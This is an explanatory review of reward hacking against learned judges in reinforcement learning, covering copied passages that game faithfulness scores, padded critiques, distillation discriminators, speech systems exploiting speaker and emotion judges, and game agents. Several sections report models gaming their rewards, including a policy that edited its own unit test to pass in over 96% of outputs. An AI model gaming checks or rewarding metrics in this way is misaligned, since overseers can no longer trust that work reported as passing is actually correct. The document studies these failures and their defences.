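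The trained policies did worse than the base model on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research with known answers. Counting only answers that a model states itself, they were right 21% of the time, compared with 51% for the base model. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). A judge without access to the right answers would still have rated the copies as highly faithful.

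Copying also made the judge fail silently. RAGAS Faithfulness returned no score for 28–41% of answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the base model's answers to the same questions. An average over the remaining answers hides this. If the scored answers averaged 0.95 in both cases and each missing score counted as zero, the overall average would be 0.56–0.68 for the copying policies and 0.88–0.91 for the base model. Zero may be too low for some of the unscored answers, but the share of missing scores should be reported with the average.

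### A fix that increased copying

Nagori also tested two common fixes, cleaning and a saturating format penalty, separately and together, with six matched random seeds. The penalty reduces the reward for badly formatted output, up to a limit. The copying rate rose to 0.99 with the penalty, compared with 0.27 with cleaning alone.

Part of the reason may be that GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels any penalty that all answers in a group share. Once every answer has reached the limit, or none incurs a penalty, word overlap alone determines which answer training reinforces.

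This explains how the penalty could stop working, but not why copying would increase. Copying would probably increase only if the penalty also reduced the reward from some other strategy. Prose copied from a scientific paper contains few formatting faults, so a policy that can no longer earn high reward with messy output may start copying instead.

In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a policy trained with a learned faithfulness judge in its reward hacked that reward by copying. Common defences such as a KL penalty or a penalty on copying closed one shortcut, but the policy then turned to empty sentences or refusals. The paper's remedy includes a test for empty sentences, which checks each sentence against the question alone. A sentence that the question already supports earns no credit because it adds nothing.

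In Nagori's experiments, copying lowered accuracy when the copied text replaced the answer. When the policy answered first and copied afterwards, the answer remained intact and the copying only added clutter. Some policies repeated the question inside tags, which also left accuracy intact. Copying appeared in three model families and on a general-knowledge benchmark. It also occurred every time on papers published after the models' training data ended, so the models were not reciting from memory.

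Like the paragraph from *Emma*, these copies meet one target perfectly, in this case faithfulness to the passages. Faithfulness alone doesn't show that an answer to the question is correct.

### Padding a critique

Padding exploits the way a judge counts matches. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained critic models that critique two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Rewarding only the choice is risky because a guess is right half the time. Even strong models often chose correctly for bad reasons, Gemini 2.5 Pro 26% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34%.

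They therefore added a reward for similarity to a critique by a human. A language model extracts the separate points from both texts and matches them up. Recall is here the share of the human's points that the critic also makes, and precision the share of the critic's points that match one of the human's. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The critic wrote too many critiques when the reward was recall, and repeated identical ones when the reward was an F1-style similarity. The table shows how four possible critiques would score against a human critique containing four points if the judge counted every repetition as a separate match.

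| Critique | Points made | Points that match | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused: three correct points | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Padded: all four correct points and 16 others | 20 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Half right: two correct points and two others | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half right, with one correct point written five times | 8 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

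Recall ranks the padded critique highest because extra points don't lower the score. F1 ranks it lowest because every unmatched point lowers precision. But repeating a correct point raises precision without adding content. Removing duplicates before counting would bring the last critique back to 0.50.

The difference between 0.50 and 0.60 matters because Wang and colleagues turn similarity into an extra yes/no reward, which the critic earns only if F1 is above 0.5. In this example, four repetitions are enough to earn it. The critic must also choose the right response to earn anything for its critique, but a critic that has chosen correctly can still pad its reasons.

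Before training, recall looked like the best measure. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, recall over all the human's points correctly classified 46 of 49 critiques with known quality, while F1 classified 42. F1 on core points alone classified 45, only one fewer than recall, and Wang and colleagues chose it partly because recall tends to cause reward hacking. They used the cheaper GPT-5 mini to compute it. From about 70 steps onwards, critics trained with this extra reward did better on validation data than those rewarded for the choice alone.

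A length penalty discourages padding more directly. *Read Before You Use* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, uses the open model gpt-oss-20b to score correctness between 0 and 1, and subtracts

½ × min(1, max(0, L − 2G) / 2G)

where L is the number of words in the answer and G the number in the reference. With a five-word reference, an answer of up to ten words loses nothing, one of 15 words loses 0.25, and one of 20 words or more loses 0.5. Because the penalty grows with the excess, trimming a moderately long answer always pays, but beyond four times the reference length more padding is free.

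The same reward gives zero to empty responses. "Thought process:" is not empty, and at two words it is too short to trigger the length penalty, even when the reference is a single word. It would therefore earn full reward unless the judge rejected it.

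## Imitating a teacher model: frozen and updated discriminators

Length penalties, checks for empty replies and judges trained on known exploits, such as Master-RM, protect mainly against anticipated exploits. Developers can instead keep retraining the judge on the policy's outputs, as Li and colleagues did for subtitle translation. The most direct comparison of frozen and updated judges comes from distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher.

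### Generative adversarial distillation

Companies often sell access to a model's text but not its probabilities. A student model can still learn by fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, but this gives it no feedback on its own answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Microsoft Research, November 2025) introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD), a method that supplies this feedback.

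The researchers collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. During training, the student samples eight answers to each prompt. The discriminator, a copy of the student with an extra output layer, gives each answer a score D. It learns from pairs that contain the teacher's answer and one of the student's answers to the same prompt, by minimising

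loss = −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the teacher's answer scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13. If the student's answer scores two points higher, the loss is 2.13. The scores of the eight student answers are also the rewards for GRPO, so each batch updates both models.

A standard run takes about 2,400 steps, and the first third is a warm-up in which the student fine-tunes on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to tell the two models' answers apart. Both parts of the warm-up helped a student with 7 billion parameters, which scored 50.8 with the full warm-up, 49.7 without the student's part and 49.0 without the discriminator's. The researchers explain that an untrained student's answers are too easy to tell from the teacher's, so the discriminator's scores offer little guidance.

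### The same method with a frozen discriminator

The researchers fine-tuned a student for one epoch (one pass through the data) and trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was hacking it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were very unlike the teacher's. When they kept updating the discriminator instead, they saw no sign of hacking over thousands of steps.

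The table shows the main results on LMSYS-Chat test prompts, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets. GPT-4o rated each answer alongside a reference answer it had written, and a score of 50 means the two are equally good.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 (339) | 47.5 (318) | 48.9 (438) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 (345) | 49.2 (320) | 50.8 (414) |
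| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 (322) | 50.6 (319) | 52.1 (439) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 (334) | 47.6 (329) | 48.1 (372) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 (329) | 49.7 (320) | 50.3 (395) |
| GPT-5-Chat (teacher) | 51.7 (329) | | |

Human annotators also favored the GAD student. In almost all comparisons with the original or the fine-tuned model, they preferred the GAD student more than half the time and the other model less than 30% of the time.

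The answer lengths make the claim of no hacking less certain. Every GAD student writes longer answers than the teacher, and Qwen2.5-14B's are a third longer. The paper describes GAD as keeping the original model's lengths, but that student averaged 322 tokens before training. When choosing which checkpoint to report, the researchers considered only those with lengths in an acceptable range, so the table would not show one with extremely long answers. They also told GPT-4o to consider the level of detail, which may favour longer answers, so some of the gain could come from length. Still, no GAD student in the table averages anywhere near the frozen run's 1,300 tokens.

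Sounding like the teacher also does little for mathematics. Hong, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026). GAD raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 24.2% to only 27.5%. Accuracy reached 62.5% when the teacher instead gave each answer an overall score, and 65.0% with the researchers' own method, in which the teacher writes and applies a rubric. They were testing a rival to GAD, but the gap is too large to be explained by minor differences in tuning. GPT-5.2 can work out whether a solution is right, while GAD's discriminator has to infer from examples what a right answer looks like.

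### The log ratio behind the reward

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, a September 2026 paper from Meta, derives the score that an ideal discriminator would learn. For a given prompt, let τ_i be the teacher's probability of giving answer i and q_i the student's. A pair with answer i from the teacher and answer j from the student occurs with probability τ_i q_j, and the reverse pair with probability τ_j q_i. Write d for the score of i minus the score of j. These pairs contribute

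τ_i q_j log(1 + e^(−d)) + τ_j q_i log(1 + e^d)

to the expected loss. The derivative is zero when e^d = (τ_i q_j) / (τ_j q_i), which holds for every pair of answers if

score = log(teacher's probability / student's probability) + constant

The constant can differ between prompts, but GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. An answer therefore scores high if the student gives it less often than the teacher does, and its score falls as the student gives it more often.

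Suppose that the teacher pads 2% of its answers to a prompt and the student pads 1%. Later the student pads half of them.

| | Padded answers | Concise answers |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2% | 98% |
| Student, early | 1% | 99% |
| Ideal score, early | +0.69 | −0.01 |
| Student, later | 50% | 50% |
| Ideal score, later | −3.22 | +0.67 |

If the discriminator stops learning early, padding keeps its score of +0.69 no matter how common it becomes. An updated discriminator reverses the ranking, and padding becomes less common again.

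Freezing the discriminator makes the student overshoot the teacher, even though the early scores are exactly right. With β = 1, the earlier formula for the optimum under a KL penalty would give the teacher's padding rate of 2%, because the student's old probability times the ratio equals the teacher's probability. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, and 92% of the student's answers end up padded. The frozen score is right to reward more padding at first, but it doesn't fall when the student reaches the teacher's rate.

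### Answers that the discriminator has never compared

The derivation requires both models to give every possible answer with nonzero probability. If neither has ever produced an answer, no training pair contains it, and any score for it fits the data equally well. Its score then depends on how the network extrapolates from other answers.

Extrapolation may have caused the 1,300-token answers. The fine-tuned students in the table write slightly shorter answers than the teacher, so a discriminator could learn that longer answers are more likely to be the teacher's. That pattern would roughly hold around 320 tokens but be badly wrong at 1,300. The researchers did not test this explanation. An updated discriminator trains on very long answers as soon as the student writes them, always as examples of what the teacher did not write.

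A teacher can also misjudge text that it would rarely write. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies distillation from teachers whose probabilities are available. The training signal for each token of the student's answer is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, 99.4% of the trained student's answers to competition problems reached the length limit, and 38% contained severe repetition. Of the teacher's own answers, 2.1% reached the limit and none contained severe repetition. Training raised the student's accuracy from 0.2% to 5.4%, compared with 19.6% for the teacher.

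This signal may still fail in this way, even though it is also a log ratio and stays up to date with the student, because it scores each token given the text so far. Once an answer has repeated a phrase several times, the teacher, like the student, probably assigns a high probability to further repetition, although it would hardly ever have started the loop. A ratio for the whole answer would penalize every later token for the unlikely start.

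Cui, Yan and colleagues found that, even before training, the teacher's signal ranked the student's overlong and repetitive answers highest. Excluding answers that hit the length limit from the updates raised average accuracy by 3.1 points with the same teacher. Fine-tuning the student first also reduced the collapse, much as the warm-up helps GAD.

### Forgetting old failures

An updated discriminator has its own weakness, because it compares the teacher only with the current student. When the student stops making a certain mistake, that mistake disappears from the training pairs. Later updates can then raise the mistake's score again, and the student may go back to making it.

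*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports such cycles. In its method, one language model acts as both the policy and a critic. The critic is given an expert's answer and one of the policy's answers, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. Half of the critic's pairs come from a store of all earlier policy answers. In a test on mathematics problems without this store, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, as the policy cycled through tricks that worked for a while. Eventually the critic answered "tie" by default, and learning stopped. Accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 41.3% with the store and 29.6% before training.

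Even with the store, the rewards of both policy and critic kept fluctuating on the poem-writing task. The policy's validation score also fluctuated, although it rose overall. Cai and colleagues note that some of this fluctuation could reflect real ambiguity, since many styles of poem are equally valid.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* gives GAD a similar memory, a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons that supplies half of each discriminator batch. GRPO still uses only fresh answers. In the ideal score, the student's probability then becomes an average over its present and recent behaviour.

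In the paper's example, the teacher gives one kind of answer, A, 80% of the time and another, B, 20% of the time, and the current student does the reverse. The ideal scores for A and B differ by log 16, or 2.77. If recent students gave A and B equally often, averaging them with the current student gives 35% A and 65% B, and the difference falls to 2.01. A still scores higher, but the reward reacts less to the student's latest change.

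The pool matters more for a mistake the student has stopped making. For example, the teacher might make the mistake in 0.1% of its answers, the current student in none, and recent students in 10%. Without the pool, no student answer in the batch contains the mistake, so nothing keeps its score low. With the pool, averaging the current and recent rates gives 5%, and the ideal score is log(0.001/0.05), or −3.9. But the pool also weakens the response to new mistakes. In the padding example, if padding appears in 50% of the current student's answers but still only 1% of those in the pool, its score is −2.5 instead of −3.2.

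The researchers trained two students with three random seeds each and compared them with ordinary GAD students. Three language-model judges not used in the reward rated the answers on four sets of prompts. The pool improved the average by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge, and all 24 comparisons favoured it. The researchers acknowledge that these comparisons are not independent, because they share prompts and references.

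In one run of 748 updates, the researchers also tracked how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above a fresh student answer. This accuracy averaged 89% without the pool and 90% with it. It fell below 50% six times without the pool, to a minimum of 41%, and once with the pool, to 46%. A perfect imitation would bring accuracy to about 50%. When accuracy is clearly lower, the discriminator rates the student's answers as more like the teacher's than the teacher's own, so some of the student's answers must be false positives. Accuracy near 90% means the student was still easy to distinguish from the teacher for most of the run.

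The pool covers only about 16 steps, so it can prevent quick cycles, but a mistake that disappears for 50 steps drops out of it. Storing a sample from the whole run would cover such cases.

### Student scores that are too close together

The pairwise loss trains the discriminator to separate the teacher's answers from the student's, but GRPO needs score differences among the student's own answers. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these aims conflict. For any fixed average student score, the loss is lowest when all student scores are equal. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers score 1 and −1, the average loss is 0.18. If both student answers score 0, it falls to 0.13.

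Nearly equal scores within a group are risky because GRPO enlarges small differences, including those caused by the discriminator's errors. Throughout a 1,500-step GAD run, about 8.5% of groups had scores with a standard deviation below 15% of the standard deviation of all scores at the same step.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues added a discriminator loss that pulls the eight scores in a group towards the spacing of a normal distribution. Before GRPO computes advantages, their method standardises the scores and raises their magnitudes to the power 1.5, which widens the larger gaps. With these changes, fewer than 2% of groups had such a small spread, and all of those consisted of eight identical answers. With GPT-5 as the teacher and Qwen2.5-3B as the student, the LMSYS-Chat score rose from 48.4 to 50.2. The share of answers that a separate judge preferred to the reference rose from 25% to 45%.

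Wider spacing between scores protects a ranking from noise but does not correct a wrong ranking. In the earlier example with four imitations of a novelist, the string of favourite phrases had four times the advantage of the good imitation. Raising the standardised scores to the power 1.5 would increase that to eight times. The method helps when the discriminator's errors are small and random, but it could strengthen a consistent false positive.

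### A human-likeness discriminator with checkable rewards

A discriminator can also work alongside a reward that checks correctness. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two:

reward = (1 if the output passes the check, otherwise 0) × discriminator's probability that the output is a demonstration

People usually write the demonstrations. An ideal discriminator gives an output the probability h / (h + m) of being a demonstration, where h is how often the output occurs among demonstrations and m is how often the model produces it. Like GAD's log ratio, this probability falls as the model overproduces an output, but it stays between 0 and 1.

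The first task was to fix bugs in short Python programs. When trained on unit tests alone, the model learned to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to. With the discriminator, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with tests alone, and the edits were about as small as those by human programmers.

The second task was to write stories, and the check was whether a language model preferred the story to a human one. Training with the discriminator raised the share of stories that a different, stronger model preferred to human ones from 2% to 22%. Training without the discriminator did slightly better on this measure, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of human stories. About 30% of its stories were also overwritten, a fault almost absent from the other methods' stories.

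For stories, the discriminator's input was short descriptions of plot, style and tone. When its input was the full text instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. The policy kept changing to suit the discriminator without settling on better stories, much as in the cycles that Cai and colleagues observed.

The third task tests reward hacking directly. The model has to combine numbers to reach a target and return one file with its solution and another with the test for it. It can cheat by changing the test. A separate, unaltered test shows whether the solution is right. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them contain cheating.

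Training on the model's own version of the test led to cheating in more than 96% of outputs. Damani and colleagues tried a KL penalty at two strengths, and neither prevented this. With the discriminator, cheating increased around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an output came from the model.

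The ideal formula explains why cheating fell but not why it fell so far. If cheating makes up 10% of demonstrations and only 1% of the model's passing outputs, an ideal discriminator gives a cheating output a 0.91 probability of being a demonstration and an honest one 0.48. Training on those scores would therefore raise the cheating rate back to about 10%. Stored outputs may explain why cheating stayed lower. Half of the model outputs used to train the discriminator were a random sample of all earlier passing outputs, which probably included many from the surge in cheating.

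Multiplying the check's result by the discriminator's score was also important. Adding them worked much less well on this task, though it made little difference for bug fixing. Suppose a cheating output and an honest, correct one both score 1 on the check, and the discriminator gives them 0.05 and 0.5. Adding gives them rewards of 1.05 and 1.5, while multiplying gives them 0.05 and 0.5.

### Fewer false positives or shorter-lived ones

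The 1% cheating rate is the best evidence that updating a judge reduces exploitation by the end of training, because the unaltered test shows which outputs really cheat. GAD's results are weaker evidence because they are based on answer length and preferences between answers, neither of which measures how often the discriminator mistakes a poor imitation for a good one.

A low rate of exploitation doesn't mean that the final discriminator has few false positives, because it may still accept many bad outputs that the current policy doesn't produce. The frozen GAD run suggests this, since its discriminator had trained for two epochs on the student's own answers and still failed within about 300 steps. A discriminator from the end of a full GAD run has trained on answers from more varied students and might be harder to exploit. Freezing it and training a new student against it could test this.

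The evidence so far mainly suggests that updating the judge makes false positives short-lived. The surge in cheating at step 30, the swings in story length and the dips below 50% all show exploits that appeared and then faded. If training stops while an exploit is active, the saved model keeps it. A developer who uses an updated judge therefore still needs an independent check, such as the unaltered test in the cheating experiment, to choose a checkpoint.

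## Speech: rewards for matching a speaker or an expert

Human listeners can independently check synthetic speech, because they quickly notice clicks or overlong pauses even in recordings that a learned judge scores highly.

### How a judge scores a voice

In voice cloning, a system reads a new text aloud in the voice of a short reference recording. A speaker model turns each recording into an embedding, and the judge compares the two embeddings. The company Inworld, in its *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025), converts their cosine similarity into a reward between 0 and 1:

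speaker reward = (1 + cos(reference, output)) / 2

Inworld also rewards predicted sound quality and correct words. The reward for correct words is exp(−2.5 × word error rate), based on a speech recogniser's transcript. With equal weights, raising the cosine by 0.1 increases the total reward about as much as cutting the word error rate from 4% to 2%. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (October 2026) still uses speaker cosine and word accuracy as rewards.

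Speaker verification instead gives a yes or no, based on whether the model classifies both recordings as the same speaker. To reward a way of speaking rather than a particular voice, developers can train a reward model to distinguish expert recordings from others.

### Higher similarity without a closer voice

A model can earn a higher speaker score without sounding more like the speaker. In *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission*, Klement, Masuyama and colleagues (2026) trained a model to extract one person's voice from a recording of several people. Training it partly on speaker similarity raised the speaker score from 0.47 to 0.55, but in a few examples they could hear no significant difference in the speaker's identity. When they emphasized similarity more, the model began to turn background noise into sounds resembling the target speaker, even when nobody was talking.

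They also added a barely perceptible perturbation to finished recordings, designed to raise the score from an English speaker model. Average similarity rose from 0.52 to 0.82, while transcription accuracy stayed the same. The score from a separate Chinese speaker model stayed at about 0.5, so a held-out judge can reveal this exploit. But attacking both models together raised the average to 0.99.

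Maslov, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *RAWD-TTS*, had a better result with Russian voice cloning. Training on speaker similarity alone raised cosine similarity by 0.03, as measured by both the speaker model used for the reward and an independent one, but slightly increased word errors. A real improvement would produce equal gains on both models, although Maslov and colleagues caution that automatic scores cannot rule out exploitation.

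Even an accurate speaker score can be an incomplete reward. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) first trained a Korean speech system with GRPO, rewarding transcription accuracy and the likelihood of its speech tokens, and its speech became monotonous. When they added speaker similarity to the reward, similarity rose, but the system often failed to stop at the end of a text, and its character error rate reached 42.63%, compared with 2.90% before GRPO. They describe the objective as partly "hacked". The similarity scores may still have been accurate, since a voice can stay the same however long a recording runs.

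### Speech for older listeners

Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, wanted a Cantonese system to speak as healthcare professionals do to older people. Professionals from a local hospital recorded 125 texts twice, once for older adults and once in a neutral newsreading style. The reward model converts a recording into an embedding of its speaking style and scores the recording. It is trained with the same loss as GAD's discriminator, on pairs that match an expert recording with a neutral or machine-generated one.

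Han, Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on the expert recordings, then trained it with GRPO, combining the expert reward with one for correct pronunciation. Eight people aged 66 to 83 rated how much they liked ten recordings from each system on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Average length (s) | Silence (s) | Syllable errors | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert recordings | 19.27 | 5.43 | 13.8% | 3.45 |
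| Original system | 14.52 | 3.39 | 14.9% | 2.53 |
| Fine-tuned on expert recordings | 19.62 | 5.42 | 9.9% | 3.55 |
| GRPO, frozen reward model | 27.62 | 11.51 | 11.6% | 2.70 |
| GRPO, retrained reward model, stage 1 | 20.60 | 5.95 | 8.3% | 3.54 |
| GRPO, retrained reward model, stage 2 | 19.62 | 5.36 | 7.5% | 3.78 |

Training against the frozen reward model made recordings eight seconds longer than fine-tuning alone did, and six of the extra seconds were silence. Han and colleagues conclude that the policy exaggerated the experts' slow delivery. The training pairs probably taught the reward model that slower speech is more expert-like, but contained few examples of speech that was too slow.

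Speaker similarity barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.76, so a speaker model would not have revealed the problem. The run's KL penalty, with β at 0.1, did not prevent it. A KL penalty did largely suppress a similar failure in *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (2026), where a pronunciation reward without the penalty severely lengthened the speech.

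In an example from Han and colleagues, the original reward model wrongly scored two generated recordings (3.496 and 3.67) above a genuine expert recording (2.668). Under the formula behind the model's loss, σ(difference between the scores), these scores correspond to probabilities of 70% and 73%, respectively, that the generated recording was more expert-like than the genuine one.

### Retraining on the policy's own speech

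Han and colleagues addressed this by retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs, which helps for the same reason that updating a discriminator does. In the first stage, they ran five cycles of GRPO and retraining. In each cycle, they added generated recordings to the reward model's training data and ranked them below expert speech but above the neutral examples.

The training data excluded recordings with many syllable errors, as well as the top and bottom tenth by expert reward. Excluding the top tenth is questionable because the worst false positives are likely to be there. However, once an exploit becomes common, many examples of it will fall outside the top tenth and enter the training data.

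The second stage used 5,000 new sentences that had no expert recordings. Han and colleagues grouped the policy's outputs by syllable error rate, ranked each group by the reward model's own scores, and retrained the reward model on those rankings. This exposes the reward model to more varied text but adds no information about how experts speak, so it could also reinforce the model's mistakes.

The first stage removed the extra silence and brought the listener rating back to 3.54, no better than fine-tuning alone. The policy improved on fine-tuning only after the second stage, with a rating of 3.78, and the difference was statistically significant. The retrained reward model also gave lower scores to the two generated recordings in the illustration. With eight listeners and ten recordings per system, the evidence is strong for the collapse and its repair but weaker for the final gain.

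### Imitations that outscore the real thing

The scores of 3.496 and 3.67 suggest a test. As training proceeds, developers can compare the judge's scores for the policy's outputs with its scores for genuine expert recordings that it has never trained on. Genuine recordings match the target by definition, so a judge that scores imitations well above them is rewarding something other than likeness, which here was probably slowness and pauses.

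Klement and colleagues applied similar reasoning to DNSMOS, a model that predicts how listeners would rate sound quality. Clean studio speech scores only around 3.2, but several competition entries scored above 3.5 on noisy, real-world recordings. The researchers suspected that some teams had unintentionally trained their systems to exploit DNSMOS. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) found that several quality predictors, including DNSMOS, differ widely in how easily they can be hacked.

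A judge that passes the test can still be exploited. Training reinforces a false positive if it scores higher than the policy's other outputs, even if it scores lower than genuine examples. If genuine recordings score 0.9 and the policy's usual outputs score 0.5, training will reinforce an exploit that scores 0.7. With a yes/no judge, an imitation can never score above an accepted genuine recording, so the test cannot detect exploits.

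Failing the test does not prove exploitation either, because genuine examples vary. Two recordings of the same person may differ in mood, microphone and room, while a cloning system can copy all of these from the reference recording. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports speaker similarities for human recordings and for CosyVoice 3.0 clones on a Chinese test set.

| | Similarity, rewarded speaker model | Similarity, held-out speaker model |
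|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 0.775 | 0.755 |
| Clones before GRPO | 0.830 | 0.777 |
| Clones after GRPO | 0.859 | 0.804 |

The clones outscored the human recordings even before GRPO, so reward hacking in this run cannot explain the original gap. Training then raised both scores by nearly the same amount, and native speakers preferred the trained system's clones for voice similarity. The gap is therefore worth measuring before training as well as after, and the outputs are worth listening to if the gap grows.

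The older listeners themselves rated the final policy above the experts, 3.78 to 3.45. But they were rating how much they liked the speech, which can improve without the speech becoming more like the experts'.

### A yes/no speaker check in FlexiVoice

*FlexiVoice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to speak in a reference voice with an emotion specified by a written instruction. It uses two rewards, one for the instructed emotion and one for matching the reference speaker. In some training examples the two rewards conflict, such as when the instruction is to sound happy but the reference recording is sad.

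Over four epochs of training from the same starting model, a reward based on a yes/no speaker verification check clearly improved performance, while a graded speaker similarity score left it largely unchanged or made it worse.

The paper attributes this to a conflict with the emotion reward. Speaker embeddings also reflect pitch and emotion, so expressive speech that earns a high emotion reward can lose speaker similarity. The yes/no check tolerates such changes as long as it still recognises the speaker.

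FlexiVoice makes this conflict worse by standardising each reward within a group of outputs before adding them. Suppose four outputs all have the right voice.

| Emotion reward | Standardised | Graded similarity | Standardised | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.34 | 0.70 | −1.34 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.45 | 0.74 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.78 | +0.45 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1.34 | 0.82 | +1.34 | 0 |

The small differences in similarity cancel the large differences in emotion, so the policy learns nothing from the group. With a yes/no check, all four outputs get a speaker reward of 1, so only the emotion reward affects what the policy learns.

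The experiment did not measure how often either speaker reward accepts the wrong voice, so it is not evidence about false positives. The two rewards also used different speaker models, CAM++ for the yes/no check and WavLM for the graded score, so part of the difference may come from the models rather than the threshold.

FlexiVoice's emotion scores are a harder case for the test against genuine speech. The table shows results for neutral text without a reference recording. The model that supplied the emotion reward also produced the scores in the first two columns. Listeners compared each system with genuine speech on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means equally good.

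| | Emotion recognised as instructed | Similarity to genuine emotional speech | Listener comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, genuine | 93.4% | 1.00 | 0 |
| English, before post-training | 72.4% | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| English, after | 97.4% | 0.89 | +0.91 |
| Chinese, genuine | 61.6% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Chinese, before post-training | 78.4% | 0.76 | +0.75 |
| Chinese, after | 99.8% | 0.72 | +0.60 |

In both languages, the trained system outscored genuine speech on emotion recognition. In English, listeners also heard a large improvement. In Chinese, the generated speech became less similar to genuine emotional speech, and listeners liked it no better than before. This pattern would fit a policy that learned to exaggerate emotions in ways that make them easy for the judge to label. But listeners compared only five recordings per system for each task and language, and Chen and colleagues did not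 investigate this possibility.

### Clicks that sounded emotional to the judge

*RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, December 2025) reported a clearer exploit of an emotion judge. It started from DiffRO, which calculates how small changes to the speech would alter the reward model's score and uses this gradient to train the policy directly. DiffRO can follow the gradient towards an exploit without first having to sample it, as GRPO must.

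The policy learned to add mouth clicks and harsh plosives, the bursts of air in sounds such as "p" and "t". These raised the emotion score but made the speech sound worse. Wang, Gao and colleagues responded by fine-tuning the reward model on 10,000 labelled recordings by one Mandarin speaker, with three changes intended to make it harder to fool:

- **Softer labels.** Instead of a probability of 1 for the labelled emotion, the training target is 0.92, with 0.02 for each of the other four. A policy rewarded on these softer labels gains nothing by pushing the judge's confidence beyond 0.92.
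- **Mixed recordings.** They overlay part of one recording on another and weight the two emotion labels by the length and energy of the added part. This should teach the judge that a brief sound can change the emotion only slightly.
- **Adversarial training.** They shift the judge's internal representation of a recording in the direction that most increases its error, and train it to give the right answer anyway.

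The new reward model recognised emotions better on three other collections of recordings. Accuracy rose most on a Mandarin set, from 64.4% to 81.7%, and rose from 66.0% to 68.0% on an English set. These tests use ordinary recordings rather than the outputs of a policy trained against the judge.

The listener test is more direct evidence. Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated 50 sentences for emotional expression and naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5.

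| | Emotional expression | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original system (CosyVoice2) | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO, original reward model | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO, robust reward model | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

With the original reward model, DiffRO improved emotional expression but had the lowest naturalness rating, so a listening test that covered only emotion would have missed the loss of naturalness. The robust reward model led to the highest ratings for both emotion and naturalness, although its 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly with DiffRO's. Wang, Gao and colleagues did not count clicks or plosives before and after the change, so the evidence that the exploit became rarer is indirect.

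## Game agents rewarded for following instructions: false positives against false negatives

Unlike a speech judge, which compares two recordings, the judge for a game agent following written instructions compares images of what the agent did with a sentence. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that agents trained with such judges often did worse than agents trained without one. They also tested whether false positives or false negatives do more harm.

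### Comparing behaviour with a sentence

Both judges use CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. At each step of the game, the judge embeds the agent's recent behaviour and the current instruction, and the cosine similarity between the two embeddings becomes a reward in addition to the game's own. Pixl2R uses only the latest screen, while ELLM- uses the changes over several screens.

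The walkthrough for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has 97 instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder". The judge moves on to the next instruction once the rewards for the current one add up to 2.0. An agent that lingers for four steps where the similarity is 0.5 can therefore earn the full reward for an instruction without carrying it out.

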